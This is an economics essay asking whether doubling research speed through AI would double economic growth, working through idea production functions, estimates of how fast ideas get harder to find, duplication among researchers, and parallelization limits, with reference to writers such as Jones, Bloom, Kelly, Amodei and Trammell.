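# Would Doubling Research Speed Double Economic Growth?

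## What doubling research speed could mean

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). In rich countries, much of it comes from research in the broad sense of finding better materials, machines, medicines and ways of organising work, which let the same labour and equipment produce more. Artificial intelligence can now do part of the thinking that research requires. Some forecasters infer that technology and the economy will advance faster in proportion to how fast machines think, so doubling that speed would double economic growth.

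Whether they are right depends a good deal on what doubles. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports hearing from scientists that AI has made them two or three times more productive. He then imagines doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". The scientists were describing their own output, but a decade's worth of research also includes laboratories, prototypes and months of waiting for results. Either figure could therefore be right even if the other is badly wrong.

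### Four different doublings

At a company developing a battery for electric cars, for example, chemists choose materials and design a cell, technicians build prototypes, and machines repeatedly charge and discharge the prototypes until they wear out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, estimate that conventional life testing of 123 large cells takes 1,333 days. They count a cell as worn out when its capacity has dropped to 90% of its starting value, which took their cells between 250 and 1,700 cycles. If reading, designing and analysing took another 365 days, a figure assumed here only for the arithmetic, the whole project would take 1,698 days.

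If every researcher's *thinking speed* doubled, meaning how fast they read, reason, design, code and analyse, the 365 days would shrink to about 183 and the project to 1,516. Research as a whole would be 12% faster. A real battery project followed a similar pattern. Microsoft's *How AI and HPC are speeding up scientific discovery* describes a computer search that cut 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in 80 hours. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States then made and tested one of them. PNNL (2024) put the time from receiving the candidates to a working battery at just under nine months, and the material still needed more work before it could compete with published benchmarks. A search twice as fast would have saved 40 hours. The chemists must also have done some thinking during those nine months, so faster thinking throughout would have saved more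 than that, though probably nothing close to half the time.

Hiring twice as many researchers instead doubles *research effort* (S), the quantity of researchers, human or machine, working at one time, adjusted for quality. They can divide up the reading or work on two chemistries at once. The first test result might not arrive any sooner, but the company may well end up with a better battery because it looked at more designs.

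The company could also double all its research inputs, including laboratories, instruments and testing machines as well as staff. Cells would then spend less time waiting for a free machine, if they had been waiting at all. But a cell that lasts 1,700 cycles has to go through them one after another, so a second machine can't shorten its test. The company therefore gets twice as many results after roughly the same wait. That is nearly as good as doubling research speed if the designs are independent of each other, but much less good if each design depends on the results of the last.

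The whole process, including the waiting, has to run twice as fast for the project to finish in 849 days and the next generation of batteries to start from its results that much earlier. This is *research speed* in the full sense. Hiring more people can't achieve it here, because it requires a way to learn how long a cell will last without wearing it out. Zhang and colleagues built a machine-learning method that predicted average cycle life with an error of 7.2%, using the first 50 cycles from 51% of the prototypes. They estimate that the evaluation would take 33 days instead of 1,333. The method covers only cycle life, and someone still has to build and run about half the cells. Even so, better analysis would remove most of the wait, so thinking time and waiting time are not as separate as the arithmetic above assumes.

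Forecasts of very fast progress tend to extrapolate from thinking speed, or from the number of AI researchers a data centre can run, to the pace of the whole research process. That extrapolation needs an argument to support it.

### Some economics

*Productivity* (A) is output from given amounts of labour and capital. Economists measure it as total factor productivity, and calculate its growth as the output growth that remains after accounting for more workers, better-educated workers and more equipment.

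Raising the *level* of productivity is different from raising its *growth rate*. If a better battery makes an economy 10% more productive, output rises by 10% once and then grows at its old pace. For the growth rate to rise, improvements have to keep arriving faster, year after year. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows that GDP per person in the United States has grown at close to 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, an economy doubles in about 35 years. At 4%, it would double in half that time and quadruple in 35 years. A single 10% gain, by comparison, equals about five years of growth at 2%.

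Jones also breaks the 2% growth rate into its sources. Since the 1950s, productivity has contributed about 1.3 percentage points, rising education 0.5, and a larger share of people in work 0.2. Jones attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 points to people moving into jobs that better suit their talents, which leaves about one point for research. By these estimates, which Jones says are rough, doubling research's contribution would raise growth from 2% to 3% rather than double it.

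Few people do research, but Jones explains that it can still matter that much because ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. This explanation goes back to work by the economist Paul Romer in 1990. A million workers need a million computers, but once somebody has found the recipe for a battery material, every battery factory in the world can use it at the same time. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per head, and one successful project can raise the income of a very large number of people.

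An *elasticity* is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the cause doubles the effect. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, doubling the cause multiplies the effect by 2 to the power 0.5, a rise of about 41%. With an elasticity of zero, the effect doesn't change. Elasticities of this kind are central to the idea production function, economists' equation for how fast productivity rises.

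Two inputs are *complements* when having one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* when one can replace the other. Pilots and planes are strong complements: an air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains almost nothing from ten more pilots. The planes have become a *bottleneck*, a scarce input that limits the whole however abundant the other inputs are. Predicting how long a battery will last is, up to a point, a substitute for measuring it. Much of the disagreement over AI and growth is about whether thinking and experiments are more like complements, as pilots and planes are, or more like substitutes, as battery predictions and measurements are.

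### The dispute so far

The expectation that AI will bring very rapid progress predates most of the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

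Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, extended this from machine design to progress in general. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, with each trial taking place in the real world. Humans run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. But Vinge did not think speed alone would be enough. He called a merely faster human mind "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living.

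Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, forecasts that progress will speed up in full proportion to research speed. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, and concludes that "One year would be like a millennium." This calculation assumes that progress speeds up as much as the scientists do, and it leaves out their number and extra intelligence. Kurzweil's model of computing has the same structure. Computing power V is proportional to knowledge W of how to build computers (V = C₁W), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power (dW/dt = C₂V). Together these equations give exponential growth, with no term for experiments or the time needed to build a chip factory.

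A century of data on computers showed faster growth, with the growth rate itself rising, so Kurzweil added a term for rising spending on computation. He reports that this larger model matches the data. In 2001 he went further and applied the idea to technology as a whole, claiming that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. Productivity in American private business grew 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6% a year from 2003 to 2022, according to Jones's figures. Free digital services missing from the statistics are unlikely to explain the slowdown, because growth fell even further in manufacturing, the easiest sector to measure, from 1.6% to 0.4%. Either the rate of technical progress did not keep doubling or most of the extra progress did not raise productivity. Both possibilities count against a forecast that economic growth would rise in proportion to research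 speed.

The best-known objection came from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, on the blog The Technium. In *Thinkism* (2008), he gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main example is ageing. Nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Getting them takes experiments on living things, which run at the pace of a cell's metabolism. He also argues that particle physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Kelly thinks simulations help less than one might hope, since someone has to test them against the real thing in calendar time. In a later essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistence and imagination often matter more than intelligence in science.

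Kelly aimed this argument at people who expected the world to change within days of the first superhuman AI, and it works against them. It is much weaker against a forecast of research at twice or ten times the present pace, and Kelly grants that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly. Some of the examples have also aged. Kelly treated it as absurd that an AI might solve protein folding for artificial proteins within hours. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of natural proteins, has since won its creators a Nobel Prize. Both sides can cite it, because it succeeded but learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

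Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, turned the quarrel into a question of degree. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from a little more of one input, and applies it to intelligence: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

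- the speed of the outside world, such as cells that grow at a fixed rate
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

Most of these constraints are tight at first and loosen later, for example when researchers invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment, but those set by physical law never loosen.

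Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He assumes millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The speed-up of about tenfold would be radical, but far less than proportional to the increase in research effort. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow one another and too much would have to go right the first time.

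Amodei bases his case for as much as a tenfold speedup on the history of discovery. The same few people make many of the big advances, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many advances also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes. This history is decent evidence that a shortage of good thinking sometimes held research back. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold speedup, because it covers only discoveries that turned out to be within reach and doesn't show how many more there are. Amodei calls all of it guesswork, and he has a financial interest in the claim because his company sells AI.

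Others think Amodei is too cautious. In a discussion of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly better than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why it would stop there. Amodei says in a footnote that he expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because it faces the same limits, which aren't about intelligence.

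### From thinking to GDP

Between a faster mind and a bigger economy there are three links:

thinking → research results → productivity → GDP

To get results, researchers need not only thinking but also experiments, experience from making and using things, and *outside ideas*, the knowledge that a researcher or firm takes from others. How much the results raise productivity depends on how useful they are and how much people use them, and each gain may be harder to find than the last. GDP depends on productivity, but also on education, employment and investment, which research may not affect.

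Losses along such a chain multiply. If, for illustration, each link had an elasticity of 0.5, the elasticity of the whole chain would be 0.125, and doubling thinking speed would raise the growth rate of GDP by about 9%, from 2% a year to just under 2.2%. Later links can also feed back into earlier ones. Some research produces better AI systems, which do more research, and a richer economy can pay for more laboratories and computers. This *feedback loop* could more than offset the losses, in which case doubling thinking speed would more than double the growth rate.

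## The growth equation: what one doubling of research does

Twice the research might raise growth for good, or only until the extra researchers have used up the easier discoveries. Which of these an economist predicts depends on the form of the idea production function, which ties the growth of productivity (A) to research effort (S). Paul Romer's 1990 model uses the simplest version:

growth rate of A = α × S

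The constant α is the growth that one unit of effort produces. If a million researchers produce growth of 2% a year, two million produce 4%, and growth stays at 4% for as long as they keep working. Anyone who expects twice the research to mean twice the growth is relying on this equation or one very close to it.

This assumption is demanding because 2% growth means a bigger absolute gain each year as A grows, so the same million researchers have to achieve more every year. In Romer's model they can, because their productivity rises in exact proportion to the stock of existing knowledge. Romer knew that a larger stock might instead make discovery harder, but he saw "no evidence from recent history" that it did, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) recall in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

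Five years later, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts the equation. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose about fivefold between 1950 and 1987. By Romer's equation, growth of 2% a year should have become growth of about 10%, and nothing of the kind happened. Jones therefore let existing knowledge help less, or even get in the way. In the notation now common, the equation becomes:

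growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β

The duplication exponent λ is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for instance because they repeat each other's work. The difficulty exponent β measures how much harder each percentage gain becomes as productivity rises. If λ is 1 and β is 0, the equation becomes Romer's. If β is 3 instead, an economy that has doubled its productivity needs eight times (2³) as much research to gain the next 1%.

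To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that growth has settled down to a constant. The right-hand side must then be constant too, which means that S^λ and A^β rise equally fast. S^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^β at β times the growth rate of A, so:

long-run growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S / β

The equation for long-run growth no longer contains the amount of research, only its growth rate. Two million researchers give the same long-run growth as one million if their numbers rise at the same pace, and if the numbers stop rising, growth fades towards zero. Economists call such models *semi-endogenous* because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on something the model takes as given, usually population growth. Making researchers more efficient doesn't change this. In a similar model, *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*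 (2026) finds that greater research efficiency raises the long-run level of the economy but not its long-run growth rate, though the effects during the transition may be large.

### One doubling, worked through

Suppose λ = 1, β = 3 and productivity grows 1% a year. The long-run formula then implies that research effort grows 3% a year. In this example, effort doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 3% a year from its new level.

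Growth jumps to 2% at once, because S has doubled and A has not yet changed. But with A rising at 2% a year, further gains become about 6% harder each year, while effort grows by only 3%. Growth therefore falls to about 1.94% after the first year. As growth slows, the difficulty rises more slowly too, so growth drifts back towards 1% without reaching it.

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a formula for the time it takes growth to fall halfway back, from a starting rate g₀ to the long-run rate g*:

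t = ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀) / (β × g*)

Here that is ln(1.5) / 0.03, or about 13.5 years. Solving the growth equation for other dates gives the rest of the path:

| Years after the doubling | Productivity growth per year | Productivity compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | the same |
| 13.5 | 1.5% | 10% higher |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| 100 | 1.03% | 25% higher |
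| in the limit | 1.0% | 26% higher |

The 26% follows from the equation. Once growth is back at 1%, S / A³ must be back at its old value. S is twice what it would have been, so A³ must be too, which makes A larger by a factor of the cube root of 2, or 1.26. Put another way, research effort growing at 3% a year doubles every 23 years anyway, so doubling it overnight gives the world the researchers it would otherwise have had 23 years later. Productivity ends up 23 years ahead of its old path.

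That is a large gain, but far short of a doubling of growth. Under Romer's equation, the same doubling of research would leave productivity about 2.7 times as high after a century as it would otherwise be, and the gap would keep widening.

If the *growth rate* of research effort doubles from 3% to 6% a year, long-run productivity growth also doubles, from 1% to 2%, and stays there. Productivity growth doesn't rise immediately, and it takes about 18 years to reach 1.5%. Research effort would have to double every 12 years instead of every 23, and after a century it would be 20 times what it would have been with 3% growth. A large, one-off addition of AI researchers would therefore not be enough to double economic growth permanently. Their numbers or abilities would have to keep growing fast, as they might if AI research increased its own inputs.

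Growth can stay high for a long time if one temporary boost follows another, and the growth of the past 70 years seems to have come largely from such boosts. New ideas have added roughly one percentage point a year to American growth. Jones attributes only 0.3 points of this to population growth and the other 0.7 to a rising share of people doing research, which can't rise forever. This split assumes that productivity grows a third as fast as research effort. If it is roughly right, the 3% growth of effort in the example is also temporary. With a workforce growing at 1% a year and a constant share of it in research, productivity growth would fall to about a third of a percent a year. AI researchers might then have to do a lot of work just to keep growth at its current rate.

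### Estimating how fast ideas get harder to find

The answer depends on β, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimates of it. When growth is steady, β equals λ times the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of productivity, so estimating β requires knowing how much faster research effort has grown than productivity.

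Counting researchers is difficult because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This number is their measure of research effort, so it doesn't change if spending and graduate pay both quadruple. They then divide the growth rate by this number to get *research productivity*, the growth that each effective researcher produces, which is the constant α in Romer's equation.

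Research productivity in the United States as a whole fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose by a factor of 23. Slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two in that fall, and the rest comes from additional research that did not make growth any faster.

Their most famous case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same. The narrowest industry-wide measure of research gives an 8-fold rise and the broadest a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but that is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's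 research in 1971.

Measured by β, chips are the mildest case in the study of ideas getting harder to find, though people often cite them as the clearest example. Research effort grew 6.8% a year and transistor numbers grew 35%, so with λ at 1, β is about 0.2. An 18-fold increase in effort produced a more than millionfold increase in transistors. Jones reports a β of about 3 for the American economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, whose yields rose slowly despite much more research.

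The difference greatly affects what a doubling achieves. Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway from 2% back to 1% for several values of β. The last column below adds the eventual productivity gain, 2 to the power 1/β.

| β | Years until half the extra growth has gone | Eventual productivity compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (transistors on a chip) | 203 | 32 times as high |
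| 1 | 41 | twice as high |
| 3 (US economy) | 14 | 26% higher |
| 5 | 8 | 15% higher |

All these figures assume long-run growth of 1%, which is why the faster growth lasts two centuries and looks close to Romer's model. A technology that improves as fast as chips did would become harder to improve much sooner. At 35% a year, the extra growth would halve in about six years, although the eventual gain would still be 32-fold.

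Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because economists don't agree on its value. This choice affects growth in the first years after a doubling more than the final level of productivity, because the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply a β of 1.5 for the economy instead of 3. A doubling would then initially raise growth from 1% to 1.4%, rather than to 2%, but productivity would still end up 26% higher.

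### The dispute over the estimates

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) first question what Bloom and colleagues count as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues object that an idea might just as well add a fixed number of transistors. By that measure, research productivity in chips rose 64,197-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of falling 18-fold. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues use a different definition for medicine, counting years of life saved rather than percentage gains in life expectancy.

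In their reply, which the critics published with the essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They stand by the narrower claim that *exponential* growth is getting harder to achieve, and add that their case is stronger if a field manages only linear growth while its research grows exponentially. They are surely right about economic growth, because the growth rate of GDP is a percentage. If constant effort brings constant absolute gains, β is 1. Doubling research would then eventually double productivity, but the growth rate would still fall back.

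Estimates of β differ widely even for a single crop. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, uses corn as an illustration. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields went from about 100 bushels to 150, that gain fell from 1.5% a year to 1%. These figures fit a β of 1, far below the 6 or 7 that Jones reports. Most of the gap probably comes from how research effort is measured, since Bloom and colleagues look at crop-specific research, which grew many times over.

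Guzey and colleagues also doubt that pay reflects talent. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about a fifth more than the average male graduate. If the best engineers left chips for software, the chip industry would have had to replace them with many ordinary ones, and its effective effort would have grown by less than 18-fold. This could well be true of chips, but it is a weaker explanation for the whole economy, because people who move from one kind of research to another still count in the total.

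Their complaint about total factor productivity is more serious, since the economy-wide β depends on it. In Italy it has been flat since 1970 while real GDP per person doubled. Nobody thinks Italian technology stopped improving, so things other than ideas clearly affect the measure. If American technology had advanced twice as fast as measured productivity, β would be 1.5 instead of 3, and a doubling of research would eventually improve technology by 59% instead of 26%. Some of that improvement might be missing from GDP as well, though, so forecast GDP growth wouldn't necessarily be higher.

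Fort and colleagues take this further by measuring ideas separately from growth. They matched American patents to the Census Bureau's records of all private firms with employees, and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The number of important patents, judged by citations or later inventions, also rose. Within firms, the elasticity of patents to research spending nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.48. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the growth that firms achieved for reasons unrelated to their own patents fell in the later decades.

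*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, draws on an earlier version of this work to argue that the problem is in markets. Productivity across the economy is an average weighted by market share, so it rises when more productive firms take business from less productive ones. The essay cites research showing that less productive firms have instead been gaining share. It also mentions that the stock market now values the average patent less than it used to, even though each research dollar produces more breakthrough patents.

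Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and their elasticities do not establish that research spending caused the patents. Even taken at face value, the results don't support Romer's equation, which requires patents per researcher to rise in proportion to the whole stock of earlier patents. If patents per researcher held steady, β would be 1, and a modest rise puts β somewhat below 1. An elasticity of 0.48 means that a firm with twice the research budget tends to have only about 39% more patents.

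The study does change the explanation of where the extra research gets lost. If researchers are still finding ideas at the old rate, a β estimated from productivity combines the difficulty of discovery with whatever keeps good ideas from spreading. More researchers may not help with the second problem. The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, applies this to AI in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, arguing that even millions of new AI geniuses might not bring a productivity boom because other drags on growth would remain. If so, faster growth would depend more on competition and the spread of ideas than the equation implies.

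Clancy finds that people in this debate agree on the facts more than their tone suggests. Across chips, crops, health, company accounts and national statistics, constant percentage progress has nearly always taken more and more research. The reason is much less clear. Discoveries may be getting harder to make, but Clancy also lists possible human causes, such as an ageing scientific workforce, companies retreating from basic science and the weight that academics give to citations. To the extent that these human causes matter, β reflects how people have organised research so far, and it could change.

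The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that although ideas do get harder to find, people also get better at finding them, and that growth has sped up over the very long run. The growth equation allows for this, because growth accelerates whenever λ times the growth rate of effort exceeds β times the growth rate of productivity. Growth can therefore accelerate for a time even when β is positive, provided that research effort keeps growing quickly enough.

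### Models in which new products absorb researchers

Some economists explain Jones's 1995 evidence without assuming that ideas get harder to find. They work with *Schumpeterian* models, named after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new products and firms displacing old ones. In the versions that appeared in the late 1990s, an economy has N product lines, and each improves in proportion to the number of researchers working on it:

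growth rate of A = α × S / N

A bigger economy can support more products. If researchers and product lines both double, each line has as many researchers as before, so growth stays the same. Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* modified the earlier models in this way to explain why research in rich countries had increased while growth stagnated or declined.

In these models, doubling research can still double growth permanently, depending on where the extra research comes from. If the population doubles, the number of product lines grows in step with the number of researchers, so growth doesn't change. If the population stays the same but the share of people doing research doubles, each product line gets twice as many researchers and growth doubles. It isn't obvious which case AI would resemble. AI that only did research would raise the number of researchers per product, but if cheap AI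 labour also led companies to launch many more products, each product would get fewer of the extra researchers.

Bloom and colleagues studied individual products largely to test this theory. If it were right, research productivity would stay constant within a single product line, such as transistors or corn, even if it fell across the whole economy. They found that it fell in nearly every case. It also fell in more than 85% of a broader sample of companies, although they consider those data less reliable. This is strong evidence against the strict version of the theory, but it isn't decisive, because Fort and colleagues' patent counts show no comparable decline inside firms, at least at the stage where research turns into inventions.

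The rival models differ less on whether more research makes people richer than on whether the gain keeps growing. *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?* (Jones, 1998) compares models in which ideas drive growth and finds that a larger population generally raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

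## Faster researchers compared with more researchers

When two research teams make the same discovery, the second team's result is worth almost nothing to anyone who has the first, whereas a second factory making the same car still produces cars people can drive. Jones and Williams (1999) call this duplication the "stepping on toes" effect in *Too Much of a Good Thing*. It can happen by accident, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing. Companies also duplicate research deliberately when they race to patent a more powerful computer chip, because each wants the reward for winning, even if its own work hardly speeds up the discovery.

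In the growth equation, the duplication exponent λ accounts for this waste. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, and doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers.

A simple example shows where such a number could come from. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of solving a certain problem this year, independently of the others. Two teams have a 19% chance, nearly twice that of one. Going from eight teams to sixteen raises the chance from 57% to 81%, a relative gain of about 43%, but going from sixteen to thirty-two brings a relative gain of only 19%. So λ starts close to 1 and falls as more teams work on the same problem. Researchers can avoid this by spreading out over more problems, as long as there are enough good ones.

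### Estimates of the duplication exponent

Jones and Williams estimate λ by comparing what an extra dollar of research achieves with what the average dollar achieves. American businesses spent about 2.2% of their output on research and development (R&D), and productivity grew 1.25% a year. If research produced all of that growth, each percentage point of output spent on it added 0.57 percentage points of growth on average. From comparisons between industries, they take 0.30 points as a cautious estimate of what one *more* percentage point would add. In the growth equation, λ is the extra figure divided by the average, here 0.53, and they treat about 0.5 as a lower bound. If government research counts as well, spending rises to 3.1% of output and the same calculation gives 0.74. I would not treat 0.5 as a firm lower bound, though.

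 Industries with better opportunities probably do more research in the first place, which would make extra research look more productive than it is.

Other methods give lower figures. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, which means doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 15%. They also found some publication bias. Estimates were higher in studies that counted research workers and lower in studies of only rich countries. Jones and Williams had earlier distrusted an estimate near 0.2 by the economist Sam Kortum because it relied on patents, whose numbers showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

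National statistics can't settle the matter. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the growth equation to Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States from 1948 to 2014. Its best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0 to almost 3. Research and productivity rose together so steadily (the correlation is 0.974) that the 67 years of data contain about as much information about λ as three independent observations would. The data don't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

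λ was easier to estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because its testing effort and its progress did not closely track each other. The estimate is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so doubling the testing made progress about 31% faster. Because the input is tests per day, this measures the effect of more experiments rather than more programmers. Developers may also have tested more when they had promising ideas.

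*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) compares computer-vision papers from the same period and finds an elasticity of 0.28 to 0.30 for quality-adjusted researchers and roughly half that for computing power. Doubling both would speed up progress by about a third. But comparing individual papers mostly captures what a bigger or better team gains within one project, and would not account for two teams writing the same paper.

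Values from 0.2 to 0.75 seem defensible on this evidence, so doubling research effort would speed up progress by between 15% and 68%. Most of the economy-wide estimates count spending on laboratories and equipment as well as people, so adding researchers alone would probably achieve less.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

All these estimates assume that the same exponent holds at any scale. Suppose 100 engineers need five years to double the productivity of a robot factory. If λ is 0.5, the growth equation implies that about seven trillion engineers could do it in ten minutes.

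In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, uses a robot factory to argue that adding researchers can't remove every delay. Engineers have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, before the factory produces robots any faster. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Without one, these steps take time no matter how many engineers work on them.

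He therefore adds a second input, *parallelization technology*: the means to divide research, carry out the parts side by side, coordinate them and put the results back together. His example is software from Anthropic that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then whichever of the two inputs is scarcer. If P stands for the number of researchers that existing tools can keep usefully busy, this becomes:

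effective research effort = the smaller of S and P

If a field has 5,000 researchers and tools good enough for 10,000, doubling the researchers has its full effect. Doubling them again adds nothing until somebody improves the tools, which is itself research with the same limits. This cut-off is surely too sharp, since researcher number 10,001 would presumably contribute a little.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the supply of researchers. If so, the historical estimates of λ come from a world below the ceiling and can't show where it is. That mattered little while the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year, but it could matter a great deal if AI multiplied them by a thousand. For research that AI has fully automated, where better AI means more AI researchers, he distinguishes three cases:

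- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs. The standard models then hold, including any runaway acceleration they predict.
- It improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs. Progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

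Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell still expects automated research to bring a technological explosion, but he objects that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its date, leaves out a number that hardly anyone has tried to measure.

### Why research is hard to divide

One reason is that some steps in an experiment can't start until others have finished, a property called *serial depth*. When engineers train an AI model, each adjustment starts from the result of the last one. More chips let engineers do more training runs at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten a single run. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes the same point about computation in general, with examples ranging from physical systems to decisions that build on earlier ones.

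Researchers also can't skip the sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters. With today's technology, just storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to try a few things, learn from them and choose what to try next.

The other reason is coordination. Researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks published the rule that the communication burden grows with the square of team size, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends it to teams of humans and AI. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Large organisations avoid most of those conversations by splitting into groups, but then one group may not know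 what another has already done.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with everything the first one knows, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but expects the number to remain finite. If copies could also share their internal states directly, coordination might become easy enough that the main remaining limit would be the number of research steps that must happen in order.

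Rival companies keep their results secret from each other, even when each company's own agents cooperate well. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that research groups may independently rediscover the same innovations, and advises them not to work on AI tools that are likely to appear anyway.

λ could be higher or lower for AI than for people. When a human field expands, the newcomers may be less productive than those already there, whereas the millionth copy of an AI is as able as the first. But copies also tend to have the same ideas. In the earlier example, two teams with a 10% chance each reached 19% only because they worked independently; if they were identical and made the same attempt, their combined chance would still be 10%. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He regards this lack of variety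 as a severe limitation of present AI systems but expects it to pass, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain and could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### Twice as fast or twice as many

A researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't have to coordinate with a second researcher or risk repeating their work. This is a big advantage in work that consists entirely of thinking. A mathematician who thinks a hundred times faster does a century of work in a year, whereas a hundred mathematicians at normal speed make only ten times the progress of one if λ is 0.5. Adding mathematicians also doesn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

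Strong duplication of work among researchers usually counts against forecasts of rapid progress from AI, but it also makes researchers' speed more valuable relative to their number. With the same chips, a laboratory would do better to run a few fast copies of an AI researcher than many slow ones, as far as the hardware allowed.

Experiments change the comparison, because the faster researcher still has to wait for each test. In the battery project, where testing took 1,333 of 1,698 days, doubling thinking speed made research only 12% faster. Doubling research effort would have done better than that even with λ at 0.2. In general, if thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, doubling its speed multiplies research speed by 1 / (1 − s/2). Setting this equal to 2 to the power λ gives the share at which the two doublings are equally good:

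| λ | Gain from doubling research effort | Share of time spent thinking at which doubling thinking speed does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 26% |
| 0.39 | 31% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

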